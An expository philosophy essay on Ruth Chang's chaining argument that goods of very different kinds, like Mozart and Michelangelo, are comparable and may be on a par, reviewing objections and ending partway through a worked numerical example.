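# Chaining arguments for comparability between radically different goods

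## What it means to compare goods of very different kinds

Value theory is the branch of philosophy that studies what makes things good and how good things compare. Two things can be easy to compare even when they have little in common. Mozart, for example, was clearly more creative than a hopeless sculptor. It is harder to say whether he was more creative than Michelangelo, a question Ruth Chang (2002) asks in *The Possibility of Parity*. Each was better in some respects of creativity, and neither was obviously more creative overall. It is similarly hard to compare a career as a corporate lawyer with one as a philosopher, or an afternoon in a museum with a hike in the woods. Philosophers call these hard cases. A chaining argument is meant to show that the two items in a hard case are comparable by linking them through small steps to an easy comparison.

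The question has a practical side. Chang holds, as many philosophers do, that nobody can justify choosing one option over another unless the two are comparable in whatever matters to the choice. If that is right, and if comparison really fails in hard cases, then people make some of the largest decisions of their lives without any help from reason. (Not everyone agrees. Elizabeth Anderson, for one, thinks that norms of rationality can support a choice even between options that are not comparable.)

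### Covering values and contributory values

"Mozart is better than Michelangelo" is an incomplete claim until we say in what respect he is better, such as chess, spelling or creativity. Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays on the subject calls this respect the *covering value*. Betterness is then a three-place relation, in which x is better than y *with respect to V*. Comparisons unrelated to value work the same way. A stick cannot simply be "greater" than a billiard ball, though it may be longer or lighter.

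The proverbial examples of things beyond comparison are easy to compare once V is specified. Cheese is a better housewarming gift than chalk, and oranges are better than apples for preventing scurvy. Often the situation determines V. In one of Chang's examples, the judge of a piano competition must choose between Anastice and Beatrice on the basis of musical talent. A judge who defends choosing Anastice because she played the judge's favourite Chopin has given Beatrice no reason for the decision.

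In her doctoral thesis, *Incomparability and Practical Reason*, Chang (1997) considers several ways of defending the idea that one thing can be better than another without a covering value. One is that "better" might just mean "preferred", and that people simply prefer things, in no particular respect. But suppose someone planning a holiday prefers skiing to hiking for pleasure, hiking to the Bahamas for cheapness, and the Bahamas to skiing for exoticism. These preferences seem circular, but they are consistent because the respect changes at every step. To avoid such changes, any argument that passes through a series of comparisons has to hold the covering value, V, fixed throughout.

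Another defence appeals to "all things considered" comparisons, which also seem to be made in no particular respect. Chang treats the phrase as a placeholder for a different covering value each time, since the things to consider when hiring a philosopher differ from those to consider when picking a dessert.

This requirement may seem to beg the question in hard cases, where nothing appears to combine the relevant considerations. Chang replies in the 2002 article that a covering value may be no more than a list. "Goodness as a career" might just mean salary, interest of the work, congenial colleagues, time for family, and so on. With respect to that list, a particular career as a janitor may still be worse than one as a philosopher. This is a fair answer, but on its own a list settles only the cases in which one option is at least as good on every entry. If the janitor has more time for family,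 the verdict against the janitor's career also depends on how much each entry counts.

The thesis calls the entries *contributory values*, the values that make up a covering value. Originality, clarity of thought, insight and historical sensitivity all contribute to philosophical talent, and most contributory values have further contributory values of their own. Contributory values also carry unequal weight. Originality counts for more in philosophical talent than historical sensitivity does, and if the reverse were true, "philosophical talent" would name a different value.

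How much a contributory value adds can depend on an item's other qualities. According to Chang, Fichte would gain spectacularly from having Kant's originality in place of his own, because his other qualities alone make for only middling talent. The same originality adds less to Kant, who would still be rather good without it. Beyond some point, more of one contributory value may even make an item worse with respect to the covering value. So being better in one respect and the same in all others does not entail being better overall.

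### No common unit, and no comparison at all

The word "incommensurable" is often used for two different failures. The older one dates from the Pythagoreans, who found that no ratio of whole numbers relates a square's diagonal to its side. If the side is 1, the diagonal is √2. They concluded that the two lengths had no common measure, though the real numbers provide one, since they include both 1 and √2. In value theory, two things are *incommensurable* when no common unit measures the value of both.

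According to Chang's *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)* (2013), such a unit would provide a cardinal scale, which expresses how far apart two items are. Some cardinal scales also give meaningful ratios, so a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick. Others give only intervals, which is why 20°F is not twice as hot as 10°F. An ordinal ranking puts items first, second and third, without giving the distances between them.

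Two things are *incomparable*, by contrast, when not even an ordinal comparison holds between them. Things can lack a common unit of value and still be comparable. In *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability*, Chang uses the example of someone deciding whether to spend an annual bonus on a new car or give it to Oxfam. There may be no unit that measures the value of both, and the donation may still be morally better. But if no comparison of any sort holds between two items, then no comparison in units holds either. Reiff (2013) rejects the distinction and holds that values cannot be both incommensurable and comparable.

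The literature uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" inconsistently. Joseph Raz, whose work in the 1980s shaped the modern debate, uses them interchangeably. In the current text of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, two items are incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, whether or not they are comparable in some other way. Andersson and Herlitz, in *Value Incommensurability*, use the word more broadly, for every kind of hard comparison. *Trichotomy failure* is a plainer name for the situation in which neither item is better and the two are not equally good, and it leaves open whether they are comparable.

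### Positive and negative relations

For Chang, two items are comparable when some *positive* value relation holds between them, even if neither is better and they are not equal. A positive relation, such as "better than" or "as cruel as", is a way in which the items do stand to each other, whereas a negative relation, such as "not better than", is only a way in which they do not. Her thesis compares the world to a vast painting, in which a positive claim reports the colour of some region and a negative claim only rules a colour out.

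Many comparative claims about incomparable items can still be true. Jean-Paul Sartre described a student in wartime France who had to choose between leaving to fight and staying to care for his mother. Suppose that the two options are incomparable. It may still be true that fighting is more patriotic, that neither option is worse than the other, and that both are better than spending one's days in a gambling hall. The options lack only a positive relation to each other with respect to the covering value.

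Under Chang's later, more exact definition, two items are incomparable with respect to V when every claim that a positive, basic, binary value relation holds between them with respect to V is false. A binary relation holds between exactly two items. A basic relation belongs to a set of relations that together exhaust the ways two items can compare, which includes "better than" but not "better than y but only slightly worse than z".

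The 1997 *Introduction* counted items as incomparable if no positive relation *truly* held between them, which included cases where it was indeterminate how they compared. The later definition requires it to be *false* that any such relation holds, so it excludes those cases and treats indeterminacy as a separate phenomenon.

A comparison can also fail for the merely formal reason that the value does not cover both items. Tastiness can apply to rotten eggs, even though they are not tasty, but it cannot apply to the number nine. Chang therefore calls the two *noncomparable* with respect to tastiness, rather than incomparable. Similarly, people who say that nobody can compare the intrinsic merits of the samurai code of honour and the Protestant work ethic may mean that no covering value takes in the intrinsic merits of both. They are claiming incomparability only if they mean that there is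 a covering value for both, such as goodness as a moral code, and that the comparison fails with respect to it.

All of this depends on the distinction between positive and negative value relations. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that "positive value relation" has no clear definition, though philosophers generally take it to be intuitively understandable. Chang offers a substitute for those who distrust the distinction, on which comparable items have an *evaluative difference* between them and incomparable items have none. Equally good items have a difference of zero, which counts as a difference just as zero counts as a number. The substitute helps state the issue but can do little to resolve it, because Chang treats the evaluative difference between two items as equivalent to their comparison. Someone who doubts that any positive relation holds between Mozart and Michelangelo will doubt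 for the same reasons that there is an evaluative difference between them.

### The Trichotomy Thesis

Most philosophers and economists have assumed that two items can compare in exactly three basic ways. According to this Trichotomy Thesis, if x and y are comparable with respect to a value V, then x is better than y, worse than y, or equally good in that respect. Part of the thesis's appeal comes from an analogy with measurement. If two things have a length, the first is longer than the second, shorter, or equally long. The same is true of weight and age, so it is natural to expect it of goodness too.

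Many writers go further and *define* two items as incomparable when none of the three relations holds between them, which makes the thesis true by definition. Chang thinks this builds a disputed assumption into the meaning of a word. She illustrates this with an imaginary opponent, the dichotomist, who recognises only "better" and "worse". When neither of two qualitatively identical bowls of ice cream tastes better, the dichotomist concludes that they are incomparable in tastiness.

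Most people will feel that the dichotomist has overlooked a relation between the bowls, that they are equally good, though the dichotomist may only be using the word "incomparable" oddly. Anyone who feels this already has a notion of comparability without a fixed list of relations. If "equally good" can be added to "better" and "worse", it is hard to see why a definition should rule out a fourth relation.

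The thought experiment shows only that the Trichotomy Thesis is a substantive claim that needs defending, and that without it we cannot infer incomparability from the failure of all three relations. It does not show that a fourth relation exists. In defense of the thesis, Donald Regan argues that one of the three relations always holds, and others have argued that the logic of comparative words like "taller" and "better" rules out any other relation.

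### Total and partial orders

For a fixed covering value, x ≽ y means that x is better than y or equally good. The relation is *transitive* if x ≽ y and y ≽ z together imply x ≽ z. A *total order* (mathematicians would say "total preorder", since ties are allowed) is a transitive ranking in which x ≽ y or y ≽ x for every pair. A *partial order*, as the term is used in this debate, is a transitive ranking that may include pairs for which neither holds.

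Andersson and Herlitz give an example with three pieces of fruit. The pear is better than the orange, and the apple is neither better than, worse than, nor equally as good as either of them. Here is their ranking next to a total order of the same fruit:

| Pair | A total order | The partial order |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pear and orange | Pear is better | Pear is better |
| Pear and apple | Pear is better | Unranked |
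| Apple and orange | Apple is better | Unranked |

Numbers can represent the total order, with 3 for the pear, 2 for the apple and 1 for the orange. Giving each fruit a single number can't represent the partial order, because the apple's number must be greater than, less than or equal to the pear's. Treating both missing comparisons as ties doesn't work either, because if the apple were exactly as good as the pear and the orange, those two would be equally good, which they are not.

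The partial order also has no *optimal* item, meaning one that is at least as good as every alternative. It has two *maximal* items, the apple and the pear, since nothing on the table is better than either. Amartya Sen proposes that choosing a maximal item is rational, and on that rule one may take the apple or the pear but not the orange.

A gap in a partial order shows only that none of the three relations holds between two options. The options might be incomparable, or they might stand in some positive relation that the order has no symbol for. Chang therefore complains that partial orderings, which some decision theorists favour as more permissive, still do not capture all the attitudes a rational person can take towards a pair of options.

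### Four readings of a hard case

Philosophers have read the case of Mozart and Michelangelo in four main ways. The *ignorance* reading, which Regan favours, is that one of them was more creative or they were equally creative, but people cannot tell which. The *incomparability* reading, which Raz's position supports, is that neither was more creative, they were not equally creative, and no other positive relation holds between them. The *vagueness* reading, whose best-known defender is John Broome, is that it is neither true nor false that one of them was more creative, because "more creative" has borderline cases just as "bald" does. The *parity* reading, which is Chang's, is that none of the three usual relations holds, yet the two are comparable because they stand in a fourth positive relation, being *on a par*.

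Chang needs two arguments to show that some items are on a par. The argument from small improvements is meant to show that the three usual relations all fail in some hard cases. The chaining argument is meant to show that the items in at least some of those cases are still comparable.

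## Comparing a poor instance of one good with an excellent instance of another

In the 1997 *Introduction*, Chang argues that people easily compare very different goods when one is excellent and the other is dreadful. She concludes that a popular explanation of hard cases, that some goods are too different to compare, cannot be right.

### The argument against diversity

Chang calls an item *notable* with respect to a value if it is an exceptionally fine example of that value, and *nominal* if it is an exceptionally poor one. Mozart and Michelangelo are notable with respect to creativity, while Talentlessi, a very bad artist Chang invented, is nominal. A *nominal-notable comparison* compares a nominal item of one kind with a notable item of another, such as Talentlessi with Mozart. According to Chang, these comparisons succeed by definition, since a notable bearer of a value is always better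 with respect to that value than a nominal one.

The definition requires both descriptions to concern the same covering value. Someone who calls Mozart a superb composer and Talentlessi a dreadful painter has only ranked each man within his own art, and could still doubt that the two can be compared. The comparison succeeds by definition only once we agree that Mozart was exceptionally *creative* and Talentlessi exceptionally uncreative. Almost everyone will agree to that in this example.

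Chang's opponents trace incomparability to the diversity of values. Thomas Nagel sorts values into six types (obligations, rights, utility, perfectionist ends, private commitments and self-interest) and thinks this fragmentation explains genuine dilemmas. Raz holds that some novels and war films are incomparable because they belong to different genres. Other philosophers speak of different dimensions or scales. Chang takes them all to mean that two items are incomparable when their contributory values are too different to provide a common basis for comparison.

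The argument against them has four steps:

1. Suppose that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable in creativity because their contributory values are so diverse.
2. Talentlessi has the same contributory values as Michelangelo, but to a very poor degree. He has some technical skill, for example, though hardly any.
3. The contributory values of Mozart and Talentlessi are therefore just as diverse, so these two must be incomparable in creativity as well.
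4. But Mozart was more creative than Talentlessi.

So if Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable, the diversity of their contributory values cannot be the reason. Chang thinks it plausible that the same argument works for any pair said to be incomparable because their values are diverse, since those values will also have excellent and terrible bearers.

This refutes the claim that diversity is *sufficient* for incomparability, but diversity might still produce incomparability in combination with something else, such as high achievement on both sides. The four steps also leave open whether Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, since they could be incomparable for a different reason.

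Chang thinks defenders of diversity can respond in two ways. They can explain why nominal-notable comparisons are exceptions, though she expects any such explanation to be ad hoc. Or they can appeal to something more specific than which values an item has, such as how it has them, but then diversity as such no longer explains the incomparability. Walter Sinnott-Armstrong already holds that a multiplicity of scales makes only some items incomparable, but Chang objects that he does not explain why those items and not others.

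If diversity is not sufficient, then *pluralism*, the view that there are many irreducible values, does not entail that anything is incomparable. Chang adds that *monism*, the view that all values reduce to one, does not entail that everything is comparable. Even if pleasure were the only value, the lazy pleasure of lying in the sun would differ in quality from the sharp pleasure of hearing long-awaited news. More of a value is also not always better with respect to that value, since one can be too friendly. So we cannot determine whether two items are comparable by counting the values at stake.

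### Goods that always outrank others

Nominal-notable comparisons may not work in the usual way for some pairs of goods, because one good is so much more important than the other. Suppose that any friendship is better than any sum of money. Even a dull friendship would then be better than a billion dollars.

This would still be a ranking, though an extreme one. People sometimes call one value "incommensurably higher" than another when no amount of the lesser value could equal it. James Griffin observes, in his chapter of the 1997 collection that Chang edited, that they are making an especially emphatic comparison rather than failing to compare. The dull friendship is a poor example of friendship, but it is not a nominal item with respect to a covering value on which it beats a billion dollars.

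Raz draws the opposite conclusion from friendship and money, holding that only people who regard the two as incomparable can have friends. Chang finds this hard to believe, because someone who judges a friendship to be worth more than a dollar does not thereby lose all their friends. It is more plausible that being a friend involves judging friendship to be worth *more* than money. If so, the indignation people feel at an offer to buy a friendship is evidence that they rank friendship above money.

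Even friendship probably does not always outrank money. Chang points out that the value of money depends on what it will buy. If a million dollars would pay for the only operation that could save your mother's life, the money is worth more than your friendship with Eve. The case for ranking friendship higher is strongest when the money would buy a yacht or a private ski slope. Friendships also vary in value. Chang describes two people who chat every day at a bus stop and show each other pictures of their children, and thinks that one of them could consider giving this up for a million dollars without being incapable of such a friendship. If the trade would also be worth making, a slight friendship is worse than a large enough sum, and friendship does not always outrank money.

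In a footnote to the 2002 article, Chang generalises from such cases. She says it is hard to find two kinds of good from such different spheres that no series of small improvements could make an item of one kind better than any item of the other, because the usual examples fail when we compare a pitiful version of one good with a superb version of the other. For an exchange on this point, she refers readers to two articles in *Philosophy & Public Affairs*, Laurence Tribe's "Policy Science: Analysis or Ideology?" (1972) and Griffin's "Are There Incommensurable Values?" (1977).

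The footnote matters because one version of the small-improvement argument uses a series of items whose first member is worse than a fixed alternative and whose last is better. A strict ranking would make such a series impossible. But Chang only has to show that *some* very different goods are not ranked so strictly.

### Using easy comparisons to find a covering value

Comparisons of this sort have another use in Chang's thesis. When a choice involves both morality and self-interest, there often seems to be no single value by which one option could be better overall. Chang tests this with a case in which you can either spare yourself a small inconvenience or save a distant stranger from severe physical and emotional trauma. Sparing yourself is better for you and saving the stranger is morally better, but we can also say that saving the stranger is better given both considerations. Chang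 concludes that some covering value must include both, even though it has no name, because without one we could not judge their relative importance.

The test can also fail. Suppose you are choosing between a handsome copy of *Pride and Prejudice* and an elegant chiffon scarf as a birthday present for a friend, and you ask which is intrinsically better. The book has literary merits and the scarf has sartorial ones. If there were a covering value for both, a literary masterpiece should be clearly better than an awful piece of clothing. But Chang thinks it makes no sense to say that *War and Peace* is better than a pair of seersucker bell-bottoms with respect to literary and sartorial merit together. So the intrinsic merits of the two presents have no covering value, and you have asked the wrong question. Your friend's tastes may be what matters, and you can compare the book and the scarf with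 respect to those.

James Okapal criticises a closely related argument from Chang's later work. A philosophy department must choose between Aye, who is original but hopeless at the history of the subject, and Bea, who is unoriginal but slightly better at history. Chang says that the department should prefer Aye, and that philosophical talent, as a covering value, makes originality outweigh historical sensitivity here. Okapal replies that she only asserts this explanation. He says the department could reach the same verdict by following a principle, such as "ignore historical sensitivity when originality is relevant" or "count historical sensitivity at a discount". He also objects that Chang has not distinguished covering values from mere *composites*, which are placeholders for their parts and contribute nothing of their own.

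The complaint about composites does little to weaken the argument against diversity, because that argument allows a covering value to be a mere list. Principles are a more serious alternative, because a principle might settle the easy case and have no bearing on the hard one. But Okapal's examples do not quite do this. A rule to ignore historical sensitivity would favour Aye over a superb historian who was slightly less original, which is hard to accept. Discounting historical sensitivity avoids that result only by giving it some weight against originality, which means comparing the two. Okapal may still be right that principles, rather than a further value, determine the weights, but for comparability it matters more that the same weights apply in the easy case and the hard one.

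### Whether the easy comparison involves a trade-off

Hard cases are usually hard because each option is better in some respect. Martijn Boot (2009), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, objects that Chang's easy case seems different, because Talentlessi appears to be worse than Mozart in every respect that contributes to creativity (*Pareto-inferior*, in economists' terms). If so, we can see that Mozart was more creative without trading one contributory value against another, and the ease of the comparison is no evidence that such trades are possible.

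Boot has a similar doubt about Mozart and Michelangelo. Music and painting may just be two forms in which artists express the same contributory values. A clearer hard case would give Mozart more originality and Michelangelo more technical skill. If one of them were instead better in all respects, or if they were roughly equal in all of them, their comparability would be evident and would need no argument. (Boot is challenging Chang's argument and does not claim that the two are incomparable.)

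This criticism of the example seems fair, but the example is easy to repair. Chang's thesis includes a nominal-notable comparison in which the worse option does have an advantage. Driving to work is more relaxing than taking the train in that the car is more reliable, but the train spares its passengers the traffic. If bad tracks and switches make the trains thoroughly unreliable, the train is plainly the less relaxing way to travel, even though it keeps that advantage. We can change Talentlessi in the same way, by making him a man who paints, carves and designs fountains, all badly. He is then more versatile than Mozart, which might contribute to creativity, but Mozart is still far more creative.

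Defenders of diversity would also have trouble using Boot's objection. To say that Talentlessi is worse than Mozart in *every* respect, one has to compare their originality and skill across sculpture and music. Boot can do this because he allows that the two arts may share their contributory values, but someone who thinks that originality in music and originality in sculpture are too different to compare cannot.

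### Large differences and slight ones

The repaired examples invite another of Boot's objections. Even if the worse option has an advantage, that advantage may be slight next to what it lacks. The comparison is then easy because a large difference swamps a small one, and this would not help with two differences that are both large. Boot states the objection for careers that differ in salary and in working environment. These figures are invented to illustrate it:

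| Career | Salary | Working environment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| B | $50,000 | Excellent |
| C | $52,000 | Very poor |
| A | $150,000 | Very poor |

B is a better career than C. C pays $2,000 more, but this is trivial next to the difference between an excellent working environment and a very poor one. The difference in environment between B and A is just as large, but the difference in pay is also large. Boot says that philosophers who believe in incomparability can accept that B is better than C and still deny that B and A are comparable, because only comparing B with A requires a real trade-off. He mentions that Bernard Williams takes a similar position, on which options are incomparable when they differ significantly in the amounts of two incommensurable values but comparable when one of the differences is trivial.

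Raz made a related remark in a 1989 reply to critics, which Boot quotes. He wrote that a large amount of one thing may be better than a certain amount of another, even if a smaller amount of the first is incommensurate with that amount of the second. Donald Regan, who believes that everything is comparable, explained the remark with an example about lives. Great success in one kind of life may be worth more than modest success in another, even if modest success in one cannot be compared with modest success in the other. For instance, we might say that a great musician's life was better than a passable farmer's without being able to compare the farmer's life with a passable musician's.

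In Regan's example the kinds of life stay the same and only the degree of success changes. Anyone who holds this view already accepts nominal-notable comparisons and does not think diversity is enough to make goods incomparable, so the 1997 argument does not count against it. The view is the kind of "more specific" explanation that Chang said her opponents would need.

It also doesn't seem ad hoc. A person will prefer B to C if they think an excellent working environment is worth more than $2,000 a year, but they will prefer B to A only if they think it is worth more than $100,000. Someone could be confident that it is worth at least $10,000 and have no grounds for a more exact figure. They could then easily compare B with C, while the comparison of B with A might have no answer.

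Chang could reply in two ways. The first is that the easy comparison already involves weighing. If we say that $2,000 is slight *next to* a large difference in working environment, we are comparing the importance of salary with the importance of environment, which someone who thought the two had no common basis could not do. As Chang says about morality and self-interest, we can judge relative importance only with respect to some value. This is a good reply to anyone who denies that such trade-offs are ever possible. But a rough judgement is enough to rank B above C, and it does not follow that we can make a more exact one about B and A.

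The other reply, which Boot anticipates, is that a very poor item need not be insignificant. If C's salary were raised to $70,000, many people would still think B the better career, though few would call a difference of $20,000 a year trivial. Boot answers that a difference can matter in absolute terms and still be insignificant compared with a much larger one. That may well be true at $70,000, but it becomes less plausible as the salary rises. Anyone who ranks B above C but holds that B and A are incomparable must accept that comparability ends somewhere between $52,000 and $150,000. Chang uses the chaining argument to try to show that no small raise could end it.

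## The chaining argument, step by step

Suppose someone agrees that Mozart was more creative than Talentlessi but denies that Mozart was comparable with Michelangelo. Talentlessi could improve a little at a time until he was as good as Michelangelo. On this view, he would have to stop being comparable with Mozart at some point, and Chang finds it hard to believe that a small improvement could do that.

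### The short version of 1997

Chang first gave the argument in her 1997 *Introduction*. She imagines an artist, Talentlessi+, who has the same contributory values of creativity as Talentlessi and Michelangelo and is just slightly more creative than Talentlessi. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, and such a small improvement surely could not make the two incomparable, so Mozart is also comparable with Talentlessi+. The same reasoning applies to Talentlessi++ and to each later artist in a series leading up to Michelangelo, so Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo.

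Chang concludes that in any series of this kind, if one member is comparable with some outside item, every member is. She adds in a note that the steps need not be purely quantitative, so one artist might improve on the last by having better ideas rather than more of them.

If the chaining argument works, it shows only that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, and one of them might still have been more creative. The longer version adds the premise that neither was more creative than the other and that they were not equally creative.

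### The longer version of 2002

In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang starts from the other end of the chain, with Michelangelo. She makes him slightly worse in one respect of creativity at a time, until he is as bad as Talentlessi. Neighbours in the chain have all the same contributory values in the same way, except for a small change in one of them, which she calls a *small unidimensional difference*.

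In the 1997 version, each artist is more creative than the one before. The 2002 version doesn't require this, because a small loss in one respect may leave an item no worse overall, or even make it better. Chang gives the example of a life so full of pleasure that it is unbalanced, which a little less pleasure would improve. Some of the sculptors can be out of order in this way without affecting the argument, which requires only that the changes be small and that the sculptor at the far end be clearly comparable with Mozart.

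The philosopher Luke Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, restates the argument in seven steps. He numbers the sculptors from the bottom, so that S₀ is Talentlessi, S₁ is slightly more creative in one respect, and Sₙ is Michelangelo. (Most of them never existed, but they could have.) In slightly simplified form, the steps are:

1. Neither Mozart nor Michelangelo was more creative than the other, and they were not equally creative.
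2. Mozart is comparable with S₀, since he was more creative.
3. There is a chain S₀, S₁, …, Sₙ in which each sculptor differs from the next by a small change in one respect.
4. If Mozart is comparable with a sculptor in the chain, he is also comparable with that sculptor's neighbours.
5. So Mozart is comparable with Sₙ, who is Michelangelo.
6. So Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable, although neither was more creative and they were not equally creative.
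7. So the Trichotomy Thesis is false, and a fourth positive relation holds between them, which Chang calls parity.

Step 3 is the *existence premise*, and step 4 applies the difference principle to this chain. Chang states the principle for pairs that are *evaluatively very different*, meaning that the two items exemplify the covering value in very different respects. Mozart and each sculptor form such a pair, because his creativity lies in music and theirs in sculpture.

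The reasoning from step 2 to step 5 repeats one simple inference. Mozart is comparable with S₀, so by the principle he is comparable with S₁, and so with S₂, and after *n* uses of the principle, with Michelangelo. This reasoning doesn't depend on step 1, so Donald Regan, who thinks that one of the three usual relations always holds, could accept steps 2 to 5 and reject only step 1.

Elson treats steps 1 and 2 as uncontroversial, but he can treat step 1 this way only because he partly stipulates that "Mozart" and "Michelangelo" stand for whichever pair makes the best case for parity. Proving that Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo would therefore not refute the argument, since Chang could choose a different pair.

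Elson's version of step 1 is also weaker than Chang's. He writes that it is *not true* that Mozart was more creative, which could be because the matter is indeterminate. Chang holds that it is *false*. She needs this stronger claim because a pair whose relation is merely indeterminate doesn't have to stand in a fourth relation, which is why she argues separately against vagueness. Henrik Andersson's *Parity and Comparability* (2016), which raises a concern about the chaining argument, accordingly divides her case into three parts: the three usual relations fail, the items are not incomparable (the chaining argument), and vagueness is not responsible.

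### Comparability need not be transitive

Mozart and Michelangelo were both more creative than Talentlessi, so both are comparable with him. If comparability were transitive, it would follow that they are comparable with each other, and Chang would not need the other sculptors.

She doesn't assume that comparability is transitive, because her opponents have good reason to reject that assumption. For Sartre's student, caring for his mother and going to fight are both better than going to the gambling hall, but this hardly shows that they are comparable with each other. Almost any two options are both better than some terrible third option, so if comparability were transitive, almost all options would be comparable.

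The two assumptions look alike when written out:

- **Transitivity:** if A and B are comparable, and so are B and C, then A and C are comparable.
- **Difference principle:** if A and B are comparable, and C differs from B only by a small change in one respect, then A and C are comparable (where A is evaluatively very different from both).

If we accept that the student's options are incomparable, the example of the gambling hall refutes transitivity. It doesn't affect the difference principle, because no small change in one respect could turn days of gambling into days of caring for one's mother. The principle also doesn't require B and C to be comparable with each other. Chang thinks that neighbours in a chain very plausibly are comparable, but she points out that the argument doesn't depend on this.

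We can still connect items that differ greatly by applying the difference principle repeatedly. But each application needs another item, so whether two very different things turn out to be comparable depends on whether a suitable chain connects them. The argument therefore needs the existence premise.

### Whether the chain exists

Chang's premise is only that there is at least one pair, X and Y, for which the three usual relations fail and for which a series of small changes, each in a single respect, would turn X into something clearly comparable with Y. She doesn't claim that such a series exists for every hard case. To deny the premise, one has to hold that no such series exists for any pair.

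The comparison of Mozart with Talentlessi has already shown that very different items are sometimes comparable. So we can't deny this claim on the grounds that such items are always incomparable, however much we improve or spoil one of them.

A better objection is that the changes may not stay within a single respect. If we change one thing enough, something else may change too, an idea Chang associates with Hegel. Her example compares a legal career with a career in hang gliding, where neither is better and they are not equally good. The legal career pays $82,000. Suppose we raise its salary in small steps to $515,600, which Chang gives as the average income of the richest 1 per cent of American households. The legal career may now be clearly better. But along the way the lawyer has joined what Chang calls the "ranks of upper-class swells", and this social position may be a value that the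 original career lacked.

The difference principle doesn't cover the step at which the new position arrives. For example, if it arrives at $400,000, the raise from $399,000 is small in money, but it adds a contributory value as well as increasing one. We then can't infer anything about the $82,000 career from the fact that the $515,600 career is comparable with hang gliding. If every chain had a step like this, the existence premise would be false.

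Chang thinks it is clear that not every chain does. Talentlessi already has some technical skill and some originality, and needs only more of both. One might reply that a great sculptor has something a hopeless one lacks entirely, such as a style of his own. Chang has two remedies for cases like this.

The first is to give the earlier items a little of the new value. Talentlessi could have a faint and unattractive style of his own, and the lawyer could have a little social standing when earning $82,000, perhaps from belonging to a respectable club. Every item in the chain then has the same values, and each step changes only the amount of one of them.

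This remedy works, but it changes the example. Going from a lawyer with a little standing to a lawyer with none would remove a value altogether, which is the kind of step we were trying to avoid. So Chang has to begin with the lawyer who belongs to the club, and that career has to be neither better than hang gliding, nor worse, nor equally good. If the original legal career made a hard case with hang gliding, there is no obvious reason why this slightly different one should not.

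The other remedy is to use two chains. Instead of raising the lawyer's salary to $515,600, suppose we raise it only to $200,000, before any change in social position. We also make the hang gliding career worse in small steps, perhaps by reducing the number of days with good weather, until the legal career is clearly better. Now we work backwards:

1. The $200,000 legal career is comparable with the spoiled hang gliding career, because it is better.
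2. Lowering the salary in small steps back to $82,000 preserves comparability, so the original legal career is comparable with the spoiled hang gliding career.
3. Restoring the good weather in small steps also preserves comparability, so the original legal career is comparable with the original hang gliding career.

Each chain is shorter than the single long one would have been, so it is less likely to add or lose a value. The second chain requires as much care as the first, because someone who can hardly ever fly may no longer have an adventurous career.

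With these remedies the existence premise seems safe. The sculptors only have to be possible, and Chang needs only one pair for which a chain exists. Elson notes that one could deny the premise, but he criticizes the difference principle instead.

### Comparisons that follow a rule

The difference principle, however, has an exception, as Chang acknowledges. She credits an anonymous referee's comment with leading her to it.

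Many economists since the 1930s have held that we cannot compare how well off different people are. On this view, you may be better off than you were last year, but it makes no sense to ask whether your gain is larger than my loss. We can still compare some states of society by a *Pareto rule*, under which one state is better than another if at least one person is better off in it and nobody is worse off. If some people are better off and others worse off, the two states are incomparable.

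Let (10, 9) stand for a state in which your well-being is 10 and mine is 9. The state (9, 10) is better for me and worse for you, so by the Pareto rule it is incomparable with (10, 9). If your well-being in the second state rises from 9 to 10, the result is (10, 10), which is better than (10, 9) because I am better off and you are no worse off. Lowering your well-being from 10 back to 9 is then a small change in one respect that turns comparability into incomparability, which the difference principle is supposed to rule out.

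Chang responds by restricting the principle to cases where we compare two items by balancing one respect against another, as when we balance one career's high salary against another's pleasant working environment. Under the Pareto rule, we don't balance your well-being against mine, so the principle doesn't apply and the chaining argument can't begin.

She regards the restriction as useful because it shows where to expect parity and where to expect incomparability. Items are on a par if we can balance the respects but none of the three usual relations holds, and they may really be incomparable if we can't balance the respects. She admits that balancing is especially difficult in hard cases, but adds that there seems to be no general rule like the Pareto rule that would imply the items are incomparable, so we have to examine hard cases one by one.

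The exception is a bigger problem for the argument than this suggests. The Pareto rule gives a coherent partial order, so the difference principle can't follow from the idea of comparability alone. To apply the principle to Mozart and Michelangelo, Chang has to assume that we can balance the different respects of creativity against each other. Someone who thinks the two artists are incomparable may well deny this, at least when the differences on both sides are large. The lack of an explicit rule doesn't show that this person is wrong, because balancing could fail even if no rule specifies when.

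### A chain in numbers

Suppose, for example, that creativity has only two contributory values, originality and technical skill. Mozart scores 9 for originality and 5 for skill, written (9, 5). Michelangelo scores (5, 9) and Talentlessi scores (1, 1).

Suppose also that there is no exact answer to how much originality counts. Its weight, *w*, may be anything from 0.4 to 0.6, and skill gets the rest:

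creativity at weight *w* = *w* × originality + (1 − *w*) × skill

One artist is more creative than another if he scores higher at *every* admissible weight, and two artists are equally creative if they tie at every admissible weight. At a weight of 0.4, Mozart scores 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5 = 6.6, and Michelangelo scores 7.4. At 0.6, Mozart scores 7.4 and Michelangelo 6.6. So neither is more creative than the other, and they are not equally creative either, because they tie only at 0.5, which means trichotomy fails.

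The example is an illustration, not Chang's own model. She uses "weightings" as a loose metaphor for however the respects of creativity determine who is more creative. She also doubts that ranges of numbers can represent parity. In *Parity, Interval Value, and Choice* (2005), she considers models that give each item an interval of values instead of a single value. On such a model, Mozart and Michelangelo would both get the interval from 6.6 to 7.4. She argues that identical intervals have to represent equal goodness, because every item has the same interval as itself and is as good as itself. The weights example avoids making the two artists equal because it compares them weight by weight.

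It does share another limitation of the interval models, which Chang illustrates with fruit juice. Suppose that apple, orange and pineapple juice are on a par in tastiness. A mixture of apple and orange could be tastier than either without being tastier than pineapple, and the same could be true of the other two mixtures. This can't happen with two contributory values and one range of weights, because one of the three juices always falls between the other two, and anything better than both of those is also better than the one in the middle. A third contributory value could accommodate the example, but two are enough to show how a chain works.

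To build the chain, we raise Talentlessi's originality from 1 to 5 in forty steps of 0.1, and then raise his skill from 1 to 9 in eighty more. These are some of the sculptors along the way:

| Sculptor | Score at 0.4 | Score at 0.6 | Compared with Mozart (6.6 and 7.4) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
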